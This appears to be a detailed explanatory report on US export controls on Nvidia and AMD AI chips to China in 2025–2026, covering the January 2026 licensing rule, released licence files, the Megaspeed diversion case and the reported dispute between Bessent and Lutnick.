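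Rare earths were another reason for restraint towards Beijing, although this is clearer in the suspension of the affiliates rule than in the H200 decision. Meeks told the July hearing that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in negotiations with China.

Seven Democratic senators, including Warren, Kim and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, set out their objections in a letter dated 12 December (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They argued that because H200s were in limited supply, sales to China could leave fewer for American start-ups, universities and national laboratories. They asked Lutnick whether he would license H200 sales to DeepSeek, whether other agencies had taken part in the decision, and what Commerce's position had been. They also objected to the appearance of insider access, citing Huang's personal lobbying and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom.

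The letter cited Lutnick's statement at his January 2025 confirmation hearing that Chinese companies should "stop using our tools to compete with us". He later argued nearly the reverse, that the policy's aim was to keep Chinese companies using American tools. He had not publicly explained the change.

Members of the House added a legal objection on 12 January 2026, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), a Rhode Island Democrat. They considered the 25% payment "likely illegal" because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, prohibits fees in connection with export licences. They also thought the payment gave the government a financial motive to approve more chips than was safe. The administration may have found a way around the ban on fees. JD Supra's analysis pairs the new licensing rule with a measure on semiconductor imports under Section 232, a trade law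 that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The licensing rule requires testing in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country before they go on to China. A duty on their arrival could collect the money without formally being a licence fee, though the government would still have the same financial motive.

The House letter also cited a projection that China would be unable to make a chip as powerful as the H200 until 2028. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that projection is right. If Chinese firms are more than two years behind, each H200 gives them computing power they could not get at home, and the sale reduces the United States' lead. The sale reduces that lead much less if Huawei is close to catching up, and it may keep customers from leaving Nvidia. Huang, who has an obvious interest in the sales, has argued for the second view. According to Wccftech's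 *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, in May 2026 he predicted an "extraordinary year" for Huawei and said that China's industry was doing well "because we've evacuated that market".

Republicans were also among the opponents. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would have Commerce require licences for exports of certain AI chips, Roll Call (2026) reported. The vote came six days after Commerce's new rule took effect. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, had sponsored the bill, and 15 other Republicans had signed on. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post on X that said the bill would handicap Trump's dealings with China, according to ArcaMax.

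### The January 2026 rule: why an H200 qualifies and a Blackwell does not

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It did not remove the need for a licence. It moved applications for chips below two limits to case-by-case review:

- total processing performance must be less than 21,000
- total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory chips, must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second

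A chip must meet both conditions. The table applies them to the manufacturers' approximate specifications, again without the doubled figures used in advertising.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Performance score (× 16) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
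| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 is well below both limits. The MI325X comes within about 100 points of the performance limit, which suggests that BIS chose the two chips it wanted to allow and then set the limit just above them. The B200 exceeds both limits. Even if Nvidia halved its computing power, lowering its performance score to 18,000, the chip would still exceed the memory limit. The memory limit thus makes it harder to sell a slowed-down Blackwell that would still be very good at answering users' requests. The rule is also meant only for chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia could not repeat what it had done with the H20 and design a new chip to fit the limits.

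By this score, an H200 has about 44% of the power of a B200 and nearly seven times that of an H20. Lutnick could fairly say that China was getting chips a generation behind the best, and his critics that it was getting far more powerful chips than any earlier licence had allowed.

The rule attaches many conditions, several of which address the senators' worries about supply. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them. The rule also caps the combined processing performance of a given chip shipped to China at half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

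The chips also may not go to military users, and the buyer must have procedures to keep such users from renting them by remote access. The exporter must name the intended remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves, but may test only a sample of the chips.

The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but not who will use it. BIS relies largely on exporters to certify that after asking their customers, though it also checks what it calls "relevant elements" itself. Megaspeed had been hard to police because BIS similarly depended on what the seller knew about its customers.

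The easier review applies only to chips that leave the United States for users in China or Macau. Companies with Chinese headquarters or parents still face a presumption of denial everywhere else. Alibaba might therefore get a licence to install H200s in China, but its Singapore subsidiary would probably be refused one for the same chips.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

That presumption of denial matters only if such companies need a licence, and for about a year it was unclear whether they did. The problem arose in three steps.

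BIS introduced the licence requirement for these companies in November 2023. It covered two categories of advanced chip, which the regulations label "a" (the more powerful) and "b", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which governed access to AI chips worldwide. The rule had its own licence requirement for the "a" chips, so BIS moved them out of the 2023 provision. In May 2025, under Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, this left it unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied to the "a" chips, which are the strongest and include Blackwells. The weaker "b" chips clearly still needed a licence.

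On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when they are outside China. BIS presented this as a clarification of an existing requirement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) called the guidance an attempt to close a potential loophole that Commerce had created, through which Nvidia's best chips may have reached Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. Nobody has published an estimate of how many chips did.

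The companies that shipped those chips without a licence broke the rules if BIS is right, but may not have if there really was a loophole. BIS has some support in its own January rule, which says that it "maintains" the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad. That wording would make little sense if no licence were needed. But BIS has left the rules for its most important chips in doubt for a year and told its officials not to enforce the rule that covered them, so it would have difficulty punishing an exporter who relied on what it said.

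This complicates the Megaspeed case. If Apex took delivery of Blackwell systems in Singapore during that year, it could argue that it had not needed a licence. Megaspeed could make the same argument about its purchases in those months if investigators found that it had a Chinese parent. Neither company could use this argument to excuse smuggling chips into China itself.

The guidance also did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. At the July hearing Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked Kessler why Chinese companies could keep Blackwells that they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called this talking in a circle and "unacceptable". Kessler also told the committee that he did not consider the diffusion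 rule worth replacing, but he promised further action on chips.

### From licences to shipments

For months, the new licences for China produced no sales. Lutnick testified in April 2026 that no H200s had gone there. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked Lutnick for "clearer answers" on 5 May. Coons asked how many H200s Commerce had licensed, how many more it would license, and how many had shipped by 30 April. He gave Lutnick a week to reply.

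Coons was right to draw the distinction in his questions, because Lutnick's testimony could be accurate and still leave out most of what Commerce had done. Reuters reported the same month that the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, though none had received any. Its sources named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Nvidia confirmed that the government had approved licences but said it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

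By 14 July some H200s had arrived. Kessler told the House committee that a "very small quantity" had gone to mainland China and Hong Kong combined, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. This was consistent with Nvidia's results for the quarter to 26 July, when H200s for China brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data centre revenue, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). That could still be several hundred million dollars. Nvidia forecast no data centre computing revenue from China for the next quarter.

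The forecast was wrong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in China in the quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If an H200 costs around $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips. A 25% share of the revenue would be $600 million.

Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue in that quarter. If revenue matched the company's forecast of $108 billion, their share was about $10 billion, or four times what Nvidia earned from the H200 and related chips. The rest presumably includes other products, and possibly hardware for data centres outside China. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote that Nvidia "did nothing to assuage growing concerns" about sales to Asian data centres that serve Chinese AI companies.

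### The licence files

Two days after those results, the public learned how many chips Commerce had approved. Kessler had already given Congress a confidential list of applications. The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to provide such records when the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks, and Meeks and Warren had used that power to request records on the planned sales, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release the records to the public, under a provision that allows this when secrecy would harm the national interest.

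Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Inquisitr gives the exact total and the quantities for four buyers:

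| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries (games and social media) | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing) | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | about 607,900 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

The files list these chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That status dates from 11 May, before the first deliveries, so the files do not show whether any of the chips later reached China, or how many. On the rough estimate above, the $2.4 billion in sales would amount to about a tenth of the approved number.

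All four companies in the table are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) points out. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that companies on that list had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. Their share of the approvals was 31%, but their share of the chips actually sent is unknown. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Its list is also separate from the Entity List, and the January rule excludes military users as the EAR define them, without mentioning the Pentagon's list. McGuire's criticism is fairest where a company was already on the list when BIS approved the sale, because another part of the government had already publicly called it a military company.

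Mast focused on Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms named in Nvidia's applications that he called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm answered CNBC's requests for comment. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern "if" BIS had approved sales to them, which left open whether it had. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Because the ratings were all the same, they were of little use in distinguishing safe buyers from doubtful ones, and they should have prompted BIS to make its own assessment.

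BIS replied that Congress had also received information on denials, and that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. The second point has some merit, since State, Defense and Energy could have appealed an approval. But the final appeal is to the president, who had announced the policy himself, so an agency that opposed a sale had little chance of succeeding.

Opinions outside the government differed on how strict the review had been. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". But applicants who expect cuts can ask for more than they need, which weakens the ratio as evidence of strictness. Meeks said the agency appeared to have approved licences "with little scrutiny". Cameron reports that Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek he saw no sign that anyone had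 considered national security when allowing China to have the chips. The January rule does contain security conditions, so Wilcox's statement is too strong as a description of the written policy. However, the uniform "low" ratings give some reason to doubt that BIS applied those conditions seriously to each buyer.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. He added, without giving a reason, that the company had "since stopped shipping H200s to China". Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorised imports.

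## May to 11 November 2026: pressure on Lutnick inside the administration

While BIS was approving chip sales to China, officials elsewhere in the administration were urging Lutnick to act against Megaspeed. Their efforts became public mainly through reports by the New York Times and the news site Axios on 10 and 11 November 2026. Nearly everything known about the private meetings comes from the two outlets' unnamed sources.

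Bessent and Lutnick both sought the job of Treasury Secretary during the presidential transition in late 2024, and they clashed over trade policy after Trump chose Bessent, according to Curi and Caputo's Axios article *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (2026). Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, has since spoken about closed-door clashes between the two men, according to Esposito's *Leavitt Reveals What She’s Seen in Closed-Door MAGA Clashes* (2026).

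The rivalry is a reason to be cautious about what either man's allies say about the other. But it can't explain the whole dispute, because three other senior officials also sided with Bessent, according to the accounts: Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and national security adviser; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth; and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

### The warnings to Trump and Lutnick

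In October 2025, officials told Trump that Jensen Huang had a relationship with a woman they presumed to be a spy, according to unnamed sources cited in Public Trust Tracker's timeline. Cameron says the Times and ABC News both reported a briefing in late 2025, and that Trump declined to comment on it to PBS News. Starting that autumn, White House and intelligence officials also pressed Lutnick and his top advisers to act against Megaspeed, according to Axios's sources.

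A written warning followed in May 2026. Rubio oversaw the drafting of a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, according to Curi and Caputo's *Commerce Department received national security warning on Nvidia CEO affair* (2026). The memo drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and on the chip-smuggling investigation into Megaspeed. Lutnick and others received it before Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May. The Commerce Department did not comment, and the government has not released the memo.

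It is unclear how much information about chips the memo gave Lutnick. Axios's article on the memo presents it as a warning about the relationship, but a source in the article on the Situation Room says that Lutnick was personally handed a memo outlining the problems with Megaspeed. A warning about an affair would have been a reason to be careful with Nvidia's chief executive, but not necessarily a reason to blacklist his customer, Megaspeed. Evidence that Megaspeed was diverting chips would have been a reason to blacklist it, but Lutnick did not depend on Rubio for such evidence, because his own department had been investigating the company since 2024.

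On 14 May, while Trump was in China, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s. BIS had made at least some of these decisions, and perhaps most of them, well before the memo, so the timing of the report does not show that the department ignored a fresh warning. Nvidia had disclosed in February that it held an H200 licence, and Jensen Huang told Axios in March that the company had licences covering Chinese customers. The files that Congress later released show the state of the approvals on 11 May, two days before Trump's visit began.

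Other officials met Rubio's warning with silence, according to the Times report relayed in Raw Story's *Trump officials brushed off Rubio's warning about Nvidia CEO's ties* (2026). Rubio also told Trump in person. *Despite Denial, Trump Was Told on Trip to China About Spying* (Haberman, 2026) describes their conversation aboard Air Force One on the way to Beijing, shortly before Jensen Huang joined the trip at a refuelling stop in Alaska. It was at least the second time in seven months that Trump had heard about the intelligence. People with knowledge of the events said Trump was not particularly moved and went ahead with the plan to pick Huang up. One source gave CNN the same account.

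Trump disputes this. At a news conference on 9 November, a reporter asked whether he had known about the allegations during the May trip. "No, I didn't hear about it then," he replied, adding that he had learned of them "not too long ago". He was less definite when asked about an intelligence memo on Alice Huang, saying it "could have been mentioned" but "didn't make much of an impact on me" (Mesa, 2026, *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*).

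Trump's second answer weakens his first, because it allows that someone told him and that he paid little attention, which is close to what the Times's sources describe. Trump also defended Jensen Huang, who had assured him that day that he had no idea the woman was a spy. "And I really believe him," Trump said. Reporters had asked Trump the evening before whether he wished he had acted sooner on the intelligence, and he answered, "I don't think so."

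Trump's behaviour in May might have mattered to Lutnick as much as the memo did. If the reports are right, the president heard a warning about Nvidia's chief executive and then took him to meet the Chinese leadership. A Commerce Secretary who was reluctant to act against one of Nvidia's customers could have concluded that the president did not think the matter urgent.

### Three reported approvals

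Trump nevertheless approved action against suspected chip diversion three times, in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, according to Caputo and Curi's *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (2026), which Axios published on the afternoon of 11 November. The article relies on six "high-level sources" who had been briefed on the discussions or, in some cases, had heard them. It does not give the sources' departments or the number who heard the discussions themselves.

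The evidence for the three approvals is uneven. For May, the article describes the memo and a later meeting at which Bessent, Hegseth, White House officials and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act. "They were refusing," a source said. The article does not describe the approval itself. For August, it gives only the month. The 5 November approval is the only one for which it gives a setting, a list of participants and words attributed to Trump. No written order from any of the three dates is public.

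What Trump approved is also uncertain. Axios describes a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips, and export controls "particularly on Megaspeed". That could mean adding one company to the Entity List, adding several, or creating a new licensing rule for South-East Asia. BIS would have to prepare each differently, and Beijing would probably object to some much more than to others.

One official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met privately with Trump to change his mind about the limits on exports. The article calls Lutnick's conduct stalling but doesn't report how those meetings ended, which is the most important gap in its account of what followed the earlier approvals. If Lutnick persuaded Trump, he wasn't defying the president when nothing happened, but if he didn't, he failed to carry out Trump's decision, possibly twice. The article also doesn't report Trump asking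 between May and November why nothing had happened.

Kessler's part is better supported. According to Curi and Caputo, officials repeatedly warned him about Megaspeed at meetings of cabinet deputies, and he answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair* (Swanson and Mickle, 2026), in the Times, similarly reports that Kessler put off action at a deputies' meeting because the decision was up to Lutnick.

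Kessler's answer was legally wrong, because the decision belongs to the End-User Review Committee. It is not unusual, though, for an under secretary to refer a sensitive matter to his boss. The other deputies could have responded by formally proposing to list Megaspeed, but neither Axios nor the Times reports that any of them did.

Stephen Wilcox, the former BIS official, told Newsweek that it "absolutely would be unusual" for Commerce to go against the advice of departments such as Treasury and the Pentagon in a case like this. He thought BIS should have listed Megaspeed as soon as the investigation started. That seems too early, since officials open an investigation partly to find out whether they have the "reasonable cause" that a listing requires. His argument for listing the company is stronger for 2026, when the investigation was two years old and had become a criminal case.

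Axios's sources said Lutnick had spent a year "undoing" other officials' efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable because he worried these efforts would escalate the trade war with China. This fits the wider pause in blacklisting after the Busan truce. Axios cites a review of the Federal Register that found no additions to the Entity List in more than a year, a period that includes nearly all the months missing from the earlier counts.

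### The meetings of 5 November

The meetings took place on a Thursday, two days after the midterm elections, as the allegations about Alice Huang were becoming a political crisis. The day before, the Republican chairmen of three House committees had invited Jensen Huang to a closed briefing. Officials who had for months wanted Megaspeed blacklisted now had another reason to push for it, because Congress and the press would soon ask why it had not happened.

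Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Greer and Rubio in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked him why Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List. The group sided with Bessent, according to Caputo and Curi.

The accounts differ on Lutnick's reply:

- In Axios's morning article, he stammered at first and then said, "I don't know. I'll look into it."
- In its afternoon article, he appeared to agree with the group but muttered that he needed to check with the president.
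- In the Times, he answered that Commerce could now move quickly to put restrictions on Megaspeed in place.

He may have said all of these things in one conversation, but they leave quite different impressions. The first makes him seem uninformed, which is hard to believe because his department had been investigating the company for two years. One of Axios's sources dismissed that answer because Lutnick had already received the memo. The Times version is the most favourable to him. If he did say "now", he implied that something had stood in the way until then, perhaps the trade talks with China or the criminal investigation.

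The remark about the president worried the others. They had repeatedly believed that Commerce was about to impose the controls, but it never had. This time someone in the room proposed settling the matter that day, and at around 5 p.m. the group went to the Oval Office.

Trump telephoned Elon Musk, whom Axios describes as his tech adviser. Musk agreed with Rubio, Bessent, Greer and Hegseth, who argued for the controls. Only Lutnick opposed them, warning that the move "will start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump decided against Lutnick and said, "Let's get it done."

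Lutnick's warning had some basis. Under the truce, the United States had suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its mineral controls, and on the afternoon of the meeting BIS filed the notice that kept the rule suspended. But the rule would have reached thousands of companies in China, while Megaspeed was a single company in Singapore. Retaliation was much more plausible for a broad crackdown than for one listing, so Lutnick's argument is stronger if the group was discussing a broad crackdown.

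After they left the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". One source said the others told him that the president had decided and that his job was to carry out the decision. The source added that it still hadn't happened.

That complaint is weak on its own. Because of a weekend and the Veterans Day holiday, only three full working days passed between the meeting and Axios's article, and even a willing agency needs some time to prepare a listing. The approvals reported for May and August make the complaint stronger. Lutnick's offer of options may have been another delay, as the sources believed, or the ordinary next step if Trump had approved action in general without choosing a measure.

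Bessent, Hegseth and Rubio took the matter to the president instead of trying to outvote Commerce on the End-User Review Committee. That would make sense if no proposal was before the committee, if Treasury had no vote in this case, or if they did not want to overrule a cabinet colleague without Trump's support.

### What Commerce denied, and what other outlets confirmed

Axios published the article shortly after 10 a.m. on 11 November without a response from Commerce. A few hours later, it added one from the department's spokeswoman, Kristen Eichamer: "This is false. Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation."

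The statement denies the exchange between the two men in the Situation Room but does not dispute that the meeting took place or that Lutnick attended. The phrase "no such conversation" could mean that they never discussed Megaspeed that day, or only that the discussion did not go as Axios described.

For the afternoon article, Eichamer again denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but "would not immediately comment on the other allegations", in the reporters' words. That left several claims without an answer:

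- that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November
- that Lutnick and Kessler resisted pressure from other departments after the May memo
- that Lutnick had met privately with Trump to change his mind
- that the group went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned of a trade war and Trump overruled him
- that Lutnick then proposed to come back with options

These accusations are more serious than the one Commerce denied. A cabinet member could lose his job for failing to carry out a president's decision, while a sharp question from a colleague would at most embarrass him. The department's silence doesn't show that the claims are true, since it had little time to respond that day and officials often refuse to discuss what they have told a president.

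The Times provides the best support for the exchange that Commerce denied. Citing people briefed on the exchange, it also reports that Bessent confronted Lutnick at the White House that Thursday and demanded to know why the government had not already banned chip sales to Megaspeed. Two newsrooms have therefore reported the same basic event, although some of the same people may have spoken to both.

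Other news reports added less evidence than their number suggests, because some relied on earlier coverage. Politico's report of the confrontation cited the Times and Axios, as Mollman noted, and Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) attributed its headline claim to Axios. The Oval Office meeting, the call to Musk and the approvals in May and August therefore have much less support than the exchange in the Situation Room.

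The disagreement itself is more certain than any of these incidents. The Financial Times had reported that Commerce was delaying the blacklisting of Megaspeed while several agencies pushed for it. Axios could not immediately reach Treasury's spokespeople on 11 November. Two days later, however, Bessent named four agencies on television, the same four whose heads, by Axios's account, had faced Lutnick in the Situation Room.

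## 12 to 22 November 2026: Bessent blames Commerce in public

The argument over Megaspeed was mostly private until November 2026, when events in Jensen Huang's personal life made it public. On 8 November he told Nvidia's employees in a letter that he had had an extramarital affair, and that week the American press identified the woman as Alice Huang. He resigned on 12 November. AFP's *US Treasury chief blames Commerce Dept for failure in Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the board promised an investigation. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company until 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang after Trump intervened.

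The affair mattered to the export dispute because of the woman's former job. Reporters asked how a suspected intelligence asset had become close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and also what her company had bought and why the government had not blacklisted it. Mollman noted in *John Kennedy Jokes Bessent, Lutnick Could 'Stab Each Other'* that no public evidence shows Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

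On the day of the resignation, the New York Times reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick’s U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026). His reportedly close relationship with Huang had also drawn scrutiny. Megaspeed said the same day that it took its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously". Bessent went on television the next morning.

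### What Bessent said on CNBC

On 13 November, CNBC asked Bessent whether Nvidia's top processors had reached China through Megaspeed. He answered that there was "a lot of leakage in the system" and that the government was working to close it down, according to *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought the press had paid too much attention to Huang's "personal foibles" and that the real story was whether Nvidia knew its customers and had made a robust effort to prevent leakage, or had sold to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". He wanted anyone responsible at Nvidia held accountable.

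CNBC also asked Bessent whether the delays over Megaspeed frustrated him. He said he was frustrated because Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s". He added that leakage hurt American companies and gave the Chinese an advantage in the AI race.

Bessent then said that Treasury, Defense, the Trade Representative and State had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months". According to Mollman, who gives the fullest version of the remark, he added, "But Commerce has the pen, Commerce BIS has the pen". He said anyone who wanted to know more would have to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

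Bessent's word "obviously" is awkward for the government as well as for Nvidia. A pass-through company exists mainly to receive goods and send them on. Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and sent agents to Megaspeed in June 2025, so if Nvidia should have recognized Megaspeed as a pass-through, Commerce should have recognized it before long too. Megaspeed also rented out computing time, which a mere pass-through would not do, although Bessent may have meant other companies.

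On CNBC, Bessent left out the most serious accusation against Lutnick, that he had failed to carry out the president's decision. According to Caputo and Curi, Trump had approved action on chip diversion three times, most recently at a meeting that Bessent attended eight days before the interview. Bessent said that four agencies disagreed with Commerce, which is a much milder charge. He may have wanted to keep Trump's deliberations private, or the decision may have been less definite than Axios's sources made it sound.

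The interview still strengthened the evidence. Until then, the public had known about the other departments' position almost entirely from unnamed officials. Bessent, a cabinet member, described it under his own name, in what AFP called "a rare public rebuke" of one department by another. He reportedly knew the position firsthand, having sat with the heads of the other three agencies when they discussed Megaspeed.

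Lotz observed that Bessent didn't deny the reports of tension with Lutnick. But Bessent didn't describe the reported confrontation in the Situation Room, which Commerce had denied two days earlier, so his remarks support the claim of a long disagreement without confirming that exchange. CNN has also reported the confrontation, according to Mollman, which makes it the third news organisation to do so, after Axios and the Times.

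### Could the four agencies have outvoted Commerce?

In Washington, the office that "has the pen" is the one that writes a document. Bessent was right in that sense, since BIS drafts every change to the Entity List. Some reporters took him to mean that Commerce also controls the decision. Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026), for example, described Commerce as the agency in charge, although Commerce has only one vote on the End-User Review Committee.

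Of the agencies Bessent named, only State and Defense were certain of a vote there, and the Trade Representative has none. If Commerce had voted against listing Megaspeed and the agencies Bessent named had voted for it wherever they could, the result would have depended on whether Treasury had a vote in this case and on how Energy used its own:

| | Treasury votes | Treasury does not vote |
|---|---|---|
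| Energy in favour | 4–1: listed | 3–1: listed |
| Energy against | 3–2: listed | 2–2: goes to a higher level |

Bessent's side would therefore have won in three cases out of four. But Commerce could have appealed, and Treasury has no vote on either appeal body. A 3–2 win that depended on Treasury would have become a 2–2 tie in the committee of assistant secretaries. If nobody changed sides, the board of department heads, which Lutnick chairs, would have tied too, and the question would have gone to Trump. With Energy's support, State and Defense would have won 3–1 at both stages, but Commerce could still have appealed to Trump.

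If Lutnick had used every appeal, the formal procedure would have ended in the Oval Office, as the informal one reportedly did on 5 November. The four agencies' support shows how isolated Commerce was, but it could not have settled the matter if Trump disagreed with them.

The agencies also had time to complete the procedure, even by its longest route, which takes about 67 days. If an agency had proposed Megaspeed on 15 May, the last day of Trump's visit to China, and the chair had circulated the proposal that day, the case would have reached Trump by about 21 July. Bessent complained on television nearly four months after that.

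That date depends on Commerce working promptly. Commerce chairs the committee, so it could have delayed the proposal. After a vote to list, it could also have delayed the amendment, which it drafts. No other agency can publish the amendment.

A determined president can end either kind of delay. If the chair held up a proposal, the department that made it could complain to the White House, and Trump could order Lutnick to act. Commerce's control over the paperwork is most useful when the president is undecided or distracted.

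Bessent's wording suggests that the other agencies may never have formally proposed a listing or brought one to a vote. On 13 November he said that they "were in favor of" a listing, and on 22 November that they had "pushed for it". Neither phrase describes either step. If the chair had been holding back a proposal, Bessent would have had a strong reason to say so, though he may have felt unable to discuss committee business on television.

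The Trade Representative's opinion also bears on Lutnick's reported argument that action would start a trade war with China. Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, and Bessent had led the American side in the 2025 trade talks with Beijing. If both were willing to list Megaspeed, Lutnick's warning is much less convincing. They could have misjudged Beijing, but they had more reason than most to avoid wrecking an agreement they had negotiated.

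### Which chips are "above H100s"?

Taken literally, Bessent's account of Trump's limit on chips for China does not fit the administration's policy. The H200 is a better chip than the H100, and Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. Four days after the interview, Nvidia disclosed its $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of H200s and related chips. Both AFP and the Associated Press quote Bessent as saying "H100s", so a reporting error is unlikely.

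Whether an H200 counts as "above" an H100 depends on the measure. Their performance scores are the same, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the standard H100. It also reads that memory roughly 43% faster, at 4,800 gigabytes per second compared with about 3,350.

Bessent may have said the wrong number, or he may have been thinking of chip generations. The H100 and H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Blackwell came next. If "above H100s" meant Blackwell, the remark fits both the limits that BIS set in January 2026 and Megaspeed's reported contracts, which included Blackwell systems.

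On that reading, Bessent was complaining about chips that reached China without a licence, not accusing BIS of granting licences against Trump's wishes. But whether those unlicensed exports were legal doesn't depend on the chips' generation. An exporter needs a licence to send even an H100 to China, so if Megaspeed smuggled H100s there, it broke the law without exceeding the limit that Bessent attributed to Trump.

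### The reply from Commerce and Justice

Commerce did not immediately respond to Axios or the Associated Press on 13 November. Lutnick agreed to answer questions from the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to a US official cited in CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*.

Commerce's main public reply was a joint statement with the Justice Department on 17 November. The Justice Department said it was meant to "provide the facts and address inaccurate information" in press reports. The statement is a good answer to the claim that Commerce had ignored Megaspeed. Commerce investigators had spotted suspicious activity, requested Nvidia's sales records and visited the company well before the scandal.

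The departments also defended their wider record. They wrote that prosecutors under Trump had charged seventeen people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, and that Commerce's penalties in export cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

The second figure is hard to interpret because the departments didn't explain what they were comparing. In April 2023, under Biden, BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on the disk drive maker Seagate. Eighteen times that one penalty would be $5.4 billion. The departments may have been comparing averages or a particular kind of case rather than totals.

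Both departments credited the Megaspeed investigation to "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick". According to their own chronology, the investigation began in 2024, when Lutnick was still running a financial firm. But the request for Nvidia's records and the visit to Megaspeed came after he joined the government, so he can claim some of the credit.

The departments did not answer Bessent's complaint that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, or mention the list at all. They also left out the other agencies' views and the approvals that Trump had reportedly given. They said, in effect, that they were investigating the company, but a listing did not have to wait for the investigation. They did not claim that prosecutors had asked Commerce to hold off, which would have been a simple defence if true.

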